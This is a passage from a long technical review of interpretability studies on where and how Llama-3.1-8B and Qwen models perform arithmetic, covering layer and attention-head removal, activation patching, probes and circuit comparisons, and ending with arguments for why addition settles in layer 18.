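When Feucht and colleagues switched off 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model got most bare sums wrong. Other researchers have removed whole layers and measured how this affects longer mathematical solutions. This method needs no prior guess about where addition happens, so they can apply it to every layer in turn. But a layer may do many things, so a fall in maths accuracy may have little to do with arithmetic.

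Researchers remove a layer by zeroing its attention and MLP at every position in every forward pass, so the layer is missing when the model processes the question and selects its steps, as well as when it does the arithmetic.

### The layers that matter most for word problems

Nepal and colleagues removed each layer in turn from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested four versions of each model: the base model, one tuned to follow instructions, one trained on a stronger model's solutions (distillation), and one trained with rewards for correct answers (reinforcement learning). The math tests were MATH-500 and 1,000 problems from GSM8K, with 1,000 questions from TriviaQA for comparison.

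Layers 15 and 18 stood out in Llama, and layer 23 in Qwen. Removing any one of them cut maths accuracy by 60% to 80%, while accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 10% to 30% at most. The same layers stood out in all four versions, so later training had not changed the pattern.

The team then removed the attention part and the MLP of these layers separately. In Llama's layer 18, removing the attention part made little difference, but removing the MLP did almost as much damage as removing the whole layer. Feucht and colleagues found their 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, counting from 0. If Nepal and colleagues also count from 0, the two teams found the same MLP by very different methods. If Nepal and colleagues count from 1, their MLP is one layer earlier.

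In Llama's layer 15 and Qwen's layer 23, both parts contributed to the damage, and their effects added up. Layer 15 probably matters because its attention brings the numbers to the last position. *All for One* (2025) reports large losses on every arithmetic task when the last token of Llama-3-8B could not attend to earlier tokens in that layer.

Nepal and colleagues also clustered the token vectors at each layer and compared the clusters with those after the first layer, using a score that is 1 when two groupings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On maths text, the score fell steadily around the critical layers as tokens moved away from others with a similar grammatical role, while on trivia text it stayed roughly constant. So these layers rearrange the vectors a good deal on maths text, but the rearrangement need not be a calculation. The team also used only two prompts, one with 14 maths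 problems and one with 20 trivia questions.

TriviaQA is a useful but uneven comparison. A trivia answer takes a few words, and the researchers marked it correct if an accepted name appeared anywhere in the response. A maths solution takes many steps and must end in exactly the right number. Errors compound over those steps, so removing a layer needed for every long, exact answer would produce much the same pattern. The trivia results therefore show only that the model can still function without layer 18.

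### Fluent answers with wrong numbers

The wrong answers give some idea of what Qwen loses without layer 23. In one problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes and has 120 pages to read. Qwen still lays out sensible steps, correctly working out that Joy reads 0.4 pages a minute and that it should divide 120 by 0.4. It then writes 2400 instead of 300, makes another mistake converting to hours, and answers 30 hours instead of 5.

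The model can evidently still plan the solution, and it can still do some arithmetic, since it calculated 8/20 correctly. 2,400 is 120 × 20, so the model may have picked up the wrong number from the question and multiplied correctly. One printed answer isn't enough to tell whether it failed to calculate or to fetch the right numbers.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, tested calculation more directly in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They removed single layers from Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then tested them on GSM8K, short programming tasks (HumanEval+) and news summaries (XSUM). Again, some answers had a sound method but wrong arithmetic. One model correctly found that a farmer had 32 chickens laying 6 eggs a day, but then gave 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, and 364 × 7 as 2448 instead of 2548.

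Removing some layers also made the models repeat themselves, which could lower a GSM8K score even if their arithmetic was intact. To test arithmetic separately, the researchers gave the models 200 short calculations with single-digit numbers and looked only at the first token of the answer, restricting the choice to the ten digits. The models had to produce the result in one pass, so repetition could not affect the score. Removing single layers still lowered accuracy, and the team concludes that lost arithmetic accounts for part of the drop in GSM8K scores.

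This test is better evidence than the sample answers, but its useful range is narrow, from about 10% for guessing to about 60% for the intact Llama model. Reading only the first token also removes the effect of long answers, but it doesn't establish whether the removed layer computed the result or delivered the inputs.

Removing layer 23 from Qwen lowered its maths accuracy and also led to mismatched brackets in code. In one example of this kind of error, a program opens a square bracket, writes the right expression inside it and then closes it with a round one. Closing a bracket correctly requires the model to keep track of what it opened earlier, but involves no addition. Layer 23 may do several unrelated jobs, or it may do something that both tasks need, such as retrieving exact details from earlier in the text. In either case, measuring only maths accuracy would have given too narrow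 a picture of what the layer does.

The same study also tested whether retraining can restore what a model loses when layers are removed. Removing eight of Llama's 32 layers reduced its accuracy on GSM8K from 79.3% to 0.9%. The researchers then retrained all of the remaining weights on about 54,000 solutions to GSM8K training problems, written by the intact model, and accuracy rose to 51.5%. With another method of choosing the layers and broader training data, it recovered to 60.1%. That version kept about 90% of the intact model's performance on multiple-choice tests, so the lasting losses were concentrated in tasks that require writing out an answer.

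Much longer retraining did not restore arithmetic either. Minitron is a public model made by removing half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens. It scored 13% on the first-token test, compared with 58% for the original, and further fine-tuning did not restore its arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues treat this as supporting evidence only, because Minitron differs from their own models in several ways at once. All these results come from models that lost many layers, so they don't show how well Llama could relearn arithmetic after losing only layer 18. Shrestha and colleagues describe single-layer removal as "diagnostic rather than predictive".

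### Large drops from parts with no special link to arithmetic

The most damaging parts of a network to remove are often near its start. When Nepal and colleagues removed the MLP from layer 2 of Llama or layer 1 of Qwen, the models failed completely. Early layers turn tokens into something the rest of the network can use, so removing an MLP there can make a model fail at addition even if the addition happens in later layers.

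Removing a much smaller part can have the same effect. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed single attention heads from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Removing one head that had scored as extremely important lowered GSM8K accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4%. For comparison, Mishra removed three heads chosen at random from the early layers. Removing the first lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, removing the second raised it by 1.8, and removing the third lowered it by 45.4.

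Mishra calls the experiment preliminary and draws no conclusion from it. Three heads are far too few to show how common heads with this effect are, and the damaged model may have stopped producing readable answers rather than stopped reasoning. But one case shows that disabling a randomly chosen head with no known link to arithmetic can lower a model's score on a maths test by 45 points.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, offer a likely explanation. They searched for the attention heads that particular abilities depend on, without testing each head separately. Each run removes a random set of heads and records the accuracy y. The researchers then fit

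y ≈ β₀ + Σ xⱼ

where the sum runs over the removed heads and xⱼ is the estimated effect of removing head j. The fit penalises non-zero effects, so most of them end up at zero. For maths in Llama-3.1-8B, 100 runs were enough to pick out useful candidates among 1,024 heads, with about 2% of the heads missing in each run.

The search found two kinds of head. Removing a "universal" head damages maths, code and general knowledge, while each of the other heads matters mainly for one kind of task. Without one of the universal heads, Llama often repeated a single sentence on GSM8K, and answered every request in one coding test with a function that checks for prime numbers. The changes below are in percentage points, and layers and heads are numbered from 0. "Maths" is the average of GSM8K and a test of bare arithmetic, and "general" is the average of four multiple-choice tests of language and knowledge.

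| Removed from Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | General |
|---|---|---|
| Five heads selected for maths | −50.4 | −1.0 |
| Five random heads | −2.5 | −1.1 |
| Layer 1, head 29 | −81.3 | −37.9 |
| Layer 1, head 31 | −81.2 | −25.8 |

The general column shows that the heads in layer 1 are not specific to arithmetic, though the maths column alone would suggest they are. The random head whose removal hurt performance in Mishra's test may also have been a universal head. Mishra's model derives from the Qwen2.5 family, and Bair and colleagues found a universal head in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

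There is good evidence that the five maths heads are specific to maths. Removing them lowered scores more on bare arithmetic (60 points) than on GSM8K (41), as expected if the heads serve calculation. Replacing their outputs with averages instead of zeros did almost as much damage, so unfamiliar inputs to later layers explain little of the loss. Two of the heads, in layers 15 and 16, account for most of the effect on GSM8K. The researchers filtered out the universal heads before reporting these results, so we can't tell from the table how common task-specific heads are. Keeping only the task-specific heads and removing most others gave poor results, so the maths heads are necessary for maths but not sufficient.

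Nepal and colleagues have a partial control of this kind because they removed each layer in turn and only a few stood out. But removing layers one at a time can miss computation that several layers share. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) illustrates this with a different mistake, writing the wrong plus or minus sign in worked mathematics. The study measured, in five models, the logit lead of the sign the model had written over the other sign. Except in a Llama model, removing any single MLP lowered this lead by at most 0.63 logits. Removing a selected set of late MLPs together lowered it by 0.9 to 7.1 logits in three of the five models. These drops were larger than those from removing 40 matched random sets of five layers.

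### How separate arithmetic is from language

If a model has separate parts for arithmetic, its arithmetic circuit should be of little use for grammar, and vice versa. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) tested this in five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* For each of ten tasks, they estimated how much each connection from one attention head or MLP to another contributes to the right answer, and kept the top 2.5% of connections as that task's circuit.

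They then tried each circuit on every other task. The connections in the circuit carried their normal activations, and all the others carried activations from a corrupted prompt, such as one with a different calculation. The score is the recovered share used in patching, which can exceed 1 if the discarded connections were working against the right answer. Some of the results for Llama were:

| Circuit taken from | Used for calculation | Used for verb agreement | Used for choosing "he" or "she" | Used for naming a category |
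|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation (2 × 12 + 3) | 0.58 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Writing a calculation in words | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Verb agreement ("The keys … are") | 0.23 | 1.60 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Naming a category (roses are flowers) | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

The calculation circuit is nearly useless for choosing pronouns or naming categories, and on verbs it recovers only a small part of what the verb circuit does. It works on calculations written in words, scoring 0.48, so it does not depend on digits. The researchers conclude that arithmetic and language use largely separate circuits, and the broad pattern held in all five models.

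In Llama, the separation is weaker in the other direction. The circuit for naming categories scores 0.34 on calculation, more than half the calculation circuit's own score. In Google's smaller Gemma-2-2B, none of the language circuits scores above 0.09 on calculation. Some of Llama's connections may be useful for almost any prompt, as the universal heads are. The circuit for writing out a calculation in words, a task that requires reading the numbers but no arithmetic, scores higher, at 0.41. The researchers suspect that circuits of a fixed size include some connections the task doesn't need. This overlap shrank when they let the size vary by task.

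These findings depend on one method of extracting circuits, and the main tests cover only the first token of each answer. Kisako and colleagues also caution that two circuits with few connections in common may depend on each other, because a few shared connections can have a large effect.

The same researchers had earlier found an apparent separation between language and arithmetic without intervening in the models. In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2025), a linear classifier perfectly distinguished equations from ordinary text at every layer after the embedding, even when the equations were written in words. But it classified every GSM8K problem as language. The researchers take this to mean that models handle arithmetic in different regions for different formats. A simpler explanation is that the classifier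 read the vector at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, when the next thing a model usually writes is a sentence. The model does the calculations later, in forward passes that this experiment did not examine.

### Differences due to the scoring, the task and the model

The main evidence against a critical layer for maths comes from MathQA's multiple-choice problems. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* found that removing a layer caused only small losses on them, and that these losses were spread widely across the layers. But on GSM8K, where Llama-3.1-8B had to write out its solutions, the most damaging removals lowered its score by 60 points or more.

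These two tests differ in both their problems and their scoring. The same study separates the two by scoring the same questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, in different ways. When the researchers compared the probabilities that Llama gave to the possible answers, only removing the first few layers did much harm. When Llama had to write its answer, removing middle and later layers also caused substantial losses. Only the scoring changed, so some of the sensitivity of middle layers on GSM8K has to do with writing answers in general.

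But scoring can't explain everything. Bair and colleagues also scored bare arithmetic by probabilities, and removing five heads still lowered Llama's score by 60 points. Scores on their general tests, which used the same kind of scoring, barely changed. So a test that doesn't require the model to write anything can detect damage to arithmetic, as long as each answer depends on an exact calculation. MathQA may not meet this condition, because a model can sometimes rule out options without solving the problem. Many of its problems also need several steps, which even an intact model may be unable to complete in one pass. If the model was already partly guessing before the removal, it had less accuracy to lose.

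Which layers matter also depends on the task, even when the scoring stays the same. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, removing early layers lowered Llama's score by up to 30 points, while removing middle or late layers barely changed it. Looking up a stored item in a list also depended on the first few layers. Unlike both tasks, maths relies heavily on the middle layers, though code seems to share some of this reliance, at least in Qwen.

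Which layers are critical depends on the model. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model than the one Nepal and colleagues tested, removing layers 6, 23 and 35 caused the worst losses on GSM8K, each more than 50 points. Layer 35 is the model's last, and removing any one of certain heads there lowered the score by about 60 points. Little processing can follow a layer that late, so it may matter because it turns results into output. Layer 23 is critical in two Qwen models, but this is probably a coincidence, since one has 28 layers and the other 36.

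The two layer-removal studies found more similar effects of distillation than their conclusions suggest. Nepal and colleagues report that the critical layers stay the same after distillation, while *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* concludes that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly over the network. In the second study, the distilled Llama model was somewhat more robust in its later layers, but the most damaging layer removals still lowered its score by 60 points or more. Removing any single attention head in its layer 18 lowered the score by no more than about 1.5 points, as one would expect if that layer's contribution comes from its MLP.

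Layer 18 of Llama is a better candidate for an arithmetic layer than layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama, the damage comes almost entirely from one MLP, and Feucht and colleagues found neurons in that layer or the one next to it whose activity follows the sum. In Qwen, the damage comes from both attention and the MLP and extends to brackets, and Yudin's search at the level of number codes found only two of Llama's six periods. Removing either of two layers can therefore cause a similar drop in GSM8K accuracy even if one does much more arithmetic than the other.

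## The work done in the layers before and after the sum

Removing layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B harms its answers to word problems about as much as removing layer 18, although the 28 addition neurons are in layer 18. Other layers have to bring the numbers to the last token and turn the sum into a token. Most of the evidence about these other layers comes from Llama-3-8B, a slightly older model with the same 32-layer design.

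Some researchers also argue that the addition itself is spread over many layers. This is hard to establish, because a layer that only delivers the numbers or decodes the sum can be just as necessary as one that adds.

### How the numbers reach the last token

In 2023, Stolfo and colleagues concluded from patching GPT-J, which has 28 layers, that attention carries the numbers to the last token and later MLPs add them. They patched one attention part or one MLP at a time and scored the effect as

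effect = ½ × [(P′(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(s) − P′(s)) / P′(s)]

Here r is the answer to the prompt that supplied the activation, s is the answer to the prompt that received it, and P and P′ are the probabilities before and after the patch. If a patch raises the probability of r from 2% to 10% and lowers that of s from 80% to 50%, the effect is ½ × (4 + 0.6) = 2.3.

At the last token, attention in layers 11 to 18 had a large effect, peaking at layer 13, as did the MLPs around layer 20. When the two prompts had the same answer, MLPs 14 to 18 had the most effect, instead of MLPs 19 and 20. This is compatible with Kantamneni and Tegmark's view that MLPs 14 to 18 build up the sum. Partway through the addition, an MLP's output would differ between 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, even though both sums are 32.

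Stolfo and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, on questions with three numbers, which raised its accuracy to about 40%. The effect of the later MLPs at the last token appeared only after this training.

*All for One* describes a more drastic experiment on Llama-3-8B (layers are numbered from 0). The researchers cut as many connections between tokens as they could while keeping the model's answers correct. They worked mostly with sums of three numbers, such as "42 + 20 + 15 =".

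In the early layers, they used what they call context-aware mean ablation to remove information about the other numbers from each token's vector. For the "20" in that sum, they replaced its vector after a chosen number of layers with the average vector at that position over many prompts that also had 20 there but had other numbers elsewhere. The average still encodes the 20, and the fact that it belongs to a sum of three numbers, but contains nothing about the 42. At the end of the prompt, the average contains nothing about any of the three numbers. Llama-3-8B's performance barely dropped when they did this through layers 0 to 14, but collapsed when they also included layer 15.

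For the remaining layers they used attention-based peeking, which limits the tokens that each token can attend to by setting the attention scores for all others to minus infinity, so that the softmax gives them zero weight. Every token could still attend to itself and to the start-of-text marker, because cutting off the marker ruined performance. Only the last token could attend to the rest of the prompt, and only in layers 15 and 16, so from layer 17 onwards it could attend only to itself and the marker. This pruned network still solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that the intact model got right.

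So the model can do the whole calculation at the last token, after two layers have transferred information there, without first adding 42 and 20 at an earlier token. Very few of the 64 attention heads in those two layers matter. When the researchers removed them one at a time, least important first, accuracy was still 95.5% with five left. Of those five, head 21 of layer 16 attends to the first number, head 13 of layer 15 to the second, and head 3 of layer 15 to the third.

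Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues found the same order in sums of two numbers (*Modular Arithmetic*, 2025). They patched attention outputs in Llama-3-8B between prompts that shared one of the numbers. The second number reached the last token in layer 15, and the first number reached it in layer 16.

The timing is different for calendar questions, at least in Llama-3.1-8B, where the offset arrives at layer 15 but the starting day only around layer 18. Feucht and colleagues found that patching the starting day at its own token still worked until about layer 17, which suggests that attention in layer 18 moves it from that token. Layer 18 may therefore both receive the starting day and add it to the offset.

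If the two Llama models behave alike, both numbers in a plain sum are in place two layers earlier, so the MLPs of layers 16 and 17 could start combining them. This may explain why Feucht and colleagues could replace the sum's two inputs separately only about 60% of the time just before MLP 18.

These results also help determine whether Nepal and colleagues number layers from 0 or from 1 in their layer-removal study. If they count from 0, their two critical Llama layers are the one where numbers start to arrive and the one that adds. If they count from 1, those layers are 14 and 17 in 0-based numbering, and Llama-3-8B can do sums without moving any numbers between tokens in layer 14. Counting from 0 is more likely because both layers then match, although word problems involve much besides sums. Bair and colleagues, who count from 0, also found the two heads that matter most for GSM8K in layers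 15 and 16.

The pruned network kept 100% of the intact model's correct answers to "The sum of 42 and 20 is", but only 85% on the compact form "42+20=", and 77% when the researchers applied the same pruning to Llama-3.1-8B. It kept 0.5% on short word problems ("John has 42 cookies. Jane has 20 cookies. Together they have") and 0.1% on Python code. In a word problem, the early layers evidently have to connect the words before the model moves the numbers.

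The early layers contribute even to plain sums. The researchers tried four simpler ways of delaying the transfer of information between tokens, including copying each token's starting vector straight to layer 15, and none produced a correct answer. They think the model needs the early layers to process each number and the form of the problem, even though information about the numbers doesn't have to move between tokens yet.

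Cutting connections can also make a layer look more important than it is. When the researchers blocked the last token's attention to the rest of the prompt in layer 13, the otherwise intact model got worse at problems of the form A − B − C. Yet the pruned network kept 99.5% of its correct answers on these problems, even though its layer 13 passes on no information about the particular numbers.

Some models transfer numbers less abruptly. In GPT-J and the similarly sized Pythia-6.9B, the best pruned networks needed seven or eight layers of transfer, starting at layer 9, and kept fewer than two-thirds of the correct sums. In Gemma 2 9B, Baeumel and colleagues found that the numbers do not arrive until layer 28 of 42.

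### Neurons that respond to the sum in many layers

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Nikankin and colleagues argue that models calculate with a "bag of heuristics". As Naganna and colleagues describe the theory, many MLP neurons in the middle and later layers each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers or the result. For 47 + 38, one neuron might boost answers from 80 to 89, another multiples of 5, and a third odd numbers. Only 85 fits all three patterns, so the neurons' combined effect can produce the right answer even though each neuron is imprecise.

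Naganna and colleagues tested whether Llama-3-8B uses the same neurons when a calculation appears as symbols, as Python code and as a short word problem. For each format, they quickly estimated the effect of every MLP neuron from layer 16 onwards. They then patched the top 2,000 candidates in each layer one at a time and ranked them by Stolfo and colleagues' measure of effect.

The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Replacing the outputs of the shared neurons with averages sharply lowered the score of the correct answer, while doing this to the same number of random neurons had little effect. The answer also became readable at layer 19 in all three formats. Together with the pruning results, this suggests that the model needs to do more preparation in the early layers for stories and code, but uses many of the same components later on.

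This is good evidence that later MLP neurons matter as a group, but it doesn't show how the work is divided among the layers, because the researchers removed neurons from all of layers 16 to 31 at once. Their score is also lenient because it is based on the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong answer has the highest logit, 20, the ratio is 0.95, even though the model would write the wrong answer.

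They also classified the shared neurons by the patterns they match. For addition written in symbols, 79% of the labels describe the result, such as its range or remainder, and most of the rest describe one of the two numbers being added. A neuron that promotes answers from 80 to 89 would get the same label whether it helps compute the sum or translates a sum that layer 18 has already written.

When the model solved a problem in code or words but failed it in symbols, the team also copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most such failures come from different activity in the same neurons, rather than from separate circuits for each format. But the copied activations carry the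 right answer, so they might correct the output whatever had gone wrong, even if one of the numbers had never reached the last token.

Baeumel and colleagues group neurons by decimal digit instead. They gave Llama-3-8B three-digit sums without carries, such as 347 + 231, and sorted them by the calculation in one column. All sums with 7 + 1 in the units column form one class, whatever their other digits. They then gave each neuron a Fisher score, which in its standard form is

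F = variance between the class averages / variance within the classes

A neuron scores 1 if its activity averages 0 in one class and 2 in another of the same size, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The researchers consider scores above 1 strong, and they tried cutoffs from 0.4 to 1.

On average, 60% of a layer's MLP neurons, or about 8,600, belong to the group for the units, tens or hundreds digit, whereas Feucht and colleagues picked out 28 neurons in layer 18. The larger groups were selected by Fisher score, which is high if a neuron's activity depends on a digit, even if its output has no influence on the answer. Feucht and colleagues instead chose neurons that write to where the model stores the result.

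The digit groups extend over layers 15 to 24. For example, one of their neurons in layer 19 responds to whether the result is even, and one in layer 23 responds to results from 900 to 999. Both come after layer 18, so they could be responding to a sum that has already been computed. Patching one digit's group tended to change only that digit, but each patch covered nine or ten layers at once, so the results don't show that each layer contributes.

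Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of the digit groups. The Fourier account fits this, since a neuron with period 10 follows a number's last digit and one with a long period follows its rough size. All three descriptions may cover many of the same neurons. The digit groups also depend on how the model writes numbers. In Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit per pass, the researchers found a large group for the hundreds digit, a smaller and shorter-lived one for the tens, and none for the units.

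Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related split in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Baeumel and colleagues summarize it, one path estimates the size of the result and another computes its last digit. For 47 + 38, any estimate from 81 to 89, combined with a last digit of 5, gives 85. Parallel paths like these can run through the same layers, as the long and short periods do in Llama's layer 18, so they aren't evidence that addition is spread across many layers. Haiku is also a closed model, so outside researchers can't compare its layers with Llama's.

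### Stages and intermediate results

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, proposes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct adds in four stages: it recognises the form of the expression, computes the carries and the sum, represents the result's digits, and prepares the output. Yan trained linear probes on each layer's vector at the end of the prompt. By layer 14, a probe could tell apart the forms a + b, b + a and a + a almost perfectly, even when trained on two-digit sums and tested on four-digit ones. Probes could read carries and sums by layer 19, and individual digits of the result only after layer 28.

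To study the output, Yan used the logit lens, which multiplies a layer's vector by the unembedding matrix as if the network ended there. In 1,000 sums, the right answer first became the top candidate between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30. *All for One* reports a similar delay using the same method, since the correct answer is reliably among the top three candidates only from around layer 24. So the sum is readable in the residual stream for several layers before it resembles an output token.

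The evidence for the other stages is weaker. Carries and sums became readable at about the same layer, which doesn't suggest that the model works out carries first. The circles in layer 18 can also add without carries.

It is also doubtful that the digits appear late. By layer 19, the sum probe could distinguish ten neighbouring results, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit. The digit probe, which read the last digit of any three-digit sum, did well only after layer 28, but it had 1,000 examples, against about 4,000 for each range of sums. The nine-layer gap may reflect the probes' training data more than the model. Yan acknowledges that the probes show only correlation and that interventions would be needed to confirm the stages.

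Two-step calculations could give better evidence of a sequence. In "2 + 3 * 3 =", a model that works step by step must find 9 before it reaches 11. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) looked for such intermediate results in Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model with 28 layers. In 63.6% of the 4,401 expressions that the model answered correctly, the logit lens showed the intermediate result in layers 16 to 27, most often around layers 18 and 19. The intermediate result always ranked first only after an MLP, which fits the view that MLPs do the calculating.

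This makes it plausible that longer calculations occupy more layers, but the evidence is thin. The expressions used only numbers from 1 to 9, so small numbers might rank highly anyway. A fair test would count how often unrelated small numbers do. Layer 27 is also the model's last, so no later layer can use a result that first appears there. The researchers report that a linear probe could predict the intermediate result from just after the first layer. This is weak evidence of early calculation because addition is linear, so a probe that can read 3 and 4 can add them itself.

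### Several copies or one sum

The boldest claim about spread is Yudin's, that layers 18 to 22 of Llama-3.1-8B each hold an independent copy of the counting circuit. It rests on how much weekday accuracy fell from 69% when he deleted the directions that his probes read in each layer:

| Layers where he deleted the directions | Loss on weekday questions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any one of layers 15 to 17 | Almost none |
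| Any one of layers 18 to 20 | 45 to 49 |
| Layer 21 | 32 |
| Layer 22 | 21 |
| All of layers 15 to 22 | 40 |

The single-layer deletions had no effect on questions about capital cities, so the damage seems specific to counting.

Deleting one layer's directions did at least as much damage as deleting all eight layers', so these layers seem more likely to pass along a single sum than to hold backup copies of it. The smaller losses at layers 21 and 22 fit this explanation, because by layer 21 the model has probably begun to turn the sum into a weekday and so depends less on the sum itself. Feucht and colleagues could reliably find circles of weekdays at the last token only from about layer 22. When they patched from clock questions into plain sums, patching in the middle layers carried over the total, such as 26, while patching in later layers carried over the converted hour, such as 2.

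Alternatively, each layer may add part of the evidence for the right answer, and the model may need every part. Deleting any one part could then lower accuracy too, so accuracy alone doesn't rule this out. A more direct test would delete the sum at layer 18 and look for it at layer 19 with a probe trained on intact runs. If layer 19 makes its own copy, the probe should still detect the sum.

All of this is less certain because deleting twelve directions at layer 18 cost only 2 points in Yudin's first experiment. By his description, both experiments perform the same operation:

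h′ = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are twelve perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the probes' directions.

The two experiments may have used different directions. The circles at layer 18 span about 36 dimensions, so two sets of probes could pick out different parts of the same information, and later layers may rely on one part more than the other. The questions may also have differed, since the intact model scored 66% on months in the first experiment and 83% in the joint deletion experiment. The post doesn't compare the two sets of probes, so the difference remains unexplained.

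If the correct figure for deleting the directions at layer 18 is a drop of only 2 points, compared with over 40 at layer 19, then layer 19 may re-encode the sum in directions that the probes capture more fully. Layer 19 would then have a function of its own, but it still wouldn't be a backup copy of the addition.

### The Llama 8B models layer by layer

The table combines results from Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and numbers layers from 0. An entry is "established" if an intervention on the model supports it, and "inferred" if it is based on probes or an interpretation of indirect results.

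| Part of the network | What happens at the last token | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–14 | It needs no information about the numbers yet, in plain sums | Established for Llama-3-8B; not true of word problems or code | *All for One* |
| Layer 15, attention | The second number of a plain sum arrives, or the offset in a calendar question | Established | *All for One*; Baeumel and colleagues; Feucht and colleagues |
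| Layer 16, attention | The first number of a plain sum arrives | Established for Llama-3-8B | *All for One*; Baeumel and colleagues |
| Layers 16–17, MLPs | The model starts to combine the two numbers of a plain sum | Inferred | Feucht and colleagues |
| Layer 18, attention | The starting day, month or hour arrives | Inferred | Feucht and colleagues |
| Layer 18, MLP | 28 neurons do much of the addition | Established for Llama-3.1-8B | Feucht and colleagues |
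| Layers 19–20 | The stream carries the sum forward | Inferred | Yudin |
| Layers 16–31, MLPs | Neurons that match patterns in the result support the right answer | Established for the group; whether they add or decode is unknown | Naganna and colleagues |
| Layers 21–25 | The sum becomes a weekday, month or hour | Inferred | Feucht and colleagues; Yudin |
| Layers 23–31 | The right token becomes the top candidate | Inferred from the logit lens | Yan |

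## Why addition might settle in one or a few layers

Llama-3.1-8B does much of its adding with 28 neurons in layer 18 (counting from 0). This arrangement emerged from training, which adjusted all 32 layers together to predict the next token. Researchers have suggested several reasons for it, mostly in passing. Some help explain why the addition happens a little past the middle of the network, and others why so few neurons do it. It is harder to explain why those neurons are all in the same layer, since several layers could split the calculation and produce the same answer.

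### Why past the middle

The simplest reason is that the steps have to happen in order. The model can't add 6 and 8 until both have reached the same position, and it must leave enough layers to turn the sum into a token. In Llama-3-8B, both numbers are in place by layer 16, and the right answer becomes the top candidate at layer 23 at the earliest. So at least the seven MLPs in layers 16 to 22 could do the addition, and the model could use any or all of them.

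Larger models also seem to change what they do near the middle. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 one at a time on GSM8K problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers computed, including at later tokens. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on other layers, but it affected the prediction at the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half refines the prediction. For a simple calculation in Llama 3.1 8B, they also replaced each token's vector with an uninformative average. Doing this after the middle of the network made little difference, as expected if information about the numbers moves to other tokens around layers 15 and 16.

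The same team trained linear maps from the activations of a small Qwen2.5 model to those of a larger one, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. If this holds for arithmetic, the layer that does the addition should be at about the same relative depth in every model in a family. Its position varies across families. Layer 18 is 59% of the way through Llama, but Shrestha and colleagues saw frequent arithmetic errors in Qwen only when they removed deeper layers.

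Order alone doesn't explain why the numbers reach the last token so late. A two-layer transformer can learn to multiply four-digit numbers, and attention could move a 6 and an 8 to the last token in layer 5.

### One MLP is enough for a short sum

A gated MLP can multiply two values it computes from its input, and the exact trigonometric method would need only 42 of the 14,336 neurons in one of Llama's layers. A short sum therefore fits easily into one layer. If gating makes this possible, models without it should spread addition over more layers. GPT-J fits this prediction, since its MLPs aren't gated and it builds the sum over layers 14 to 18. But GPT-J also differs from Llama in many other ways, so this one comparison is weak evidence.

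This argument shows that one layer can be enough for addition, not that we should expect the computation to be in one layer. The circles don't depend on one another, so the total in the residual stream would be nearly the same if the neurons for period 2 were in layer 17 and those for period 10 in layer 19, as long as both numbers were readable at each layer. Even the products needed for a single circle could come from different layers. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* gives an example of periods split across layers, in which the MLP that favours even numbers is twelve layers before the one that works modulo 10.

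### One adder for many tasks

Goodfire suggests that Llama uses one addition mechanism for several tasks because its limited number of parameters encourages reuse. The evidence that the tasks share a mechanism is strong. Feucht and colleagues scored every neuron in the layer 18 MLP by how far it writes into each task's result subspace, and the scores for any two tasks correlated at 0.70 or higher. They also patched from month questions that Llama had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October". In 63% of these patches, the output was the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. So Llama often added correctly with the shared mechanism and then failed to convert the sum to a month. Llama also can't do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, so it probably has no separate mechanism for counting around a week, a year or a day.

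Ease of learning is a more plausible explanation for this sharing than limited space. Once a model can add, it can improve on calendar questions just by learning to treat August as an 8, which is probably faster than learning a second way to add. Space is less likely to be the reason because the adder is so small. Each of its 28 neurons has three vectors of 4,096 weights, for a total of about 344,000 weights, or 0.004% of the model, so Llama has ample room for separate adders for months, weekdays and hours. Goodfire doesn't test either explanation.

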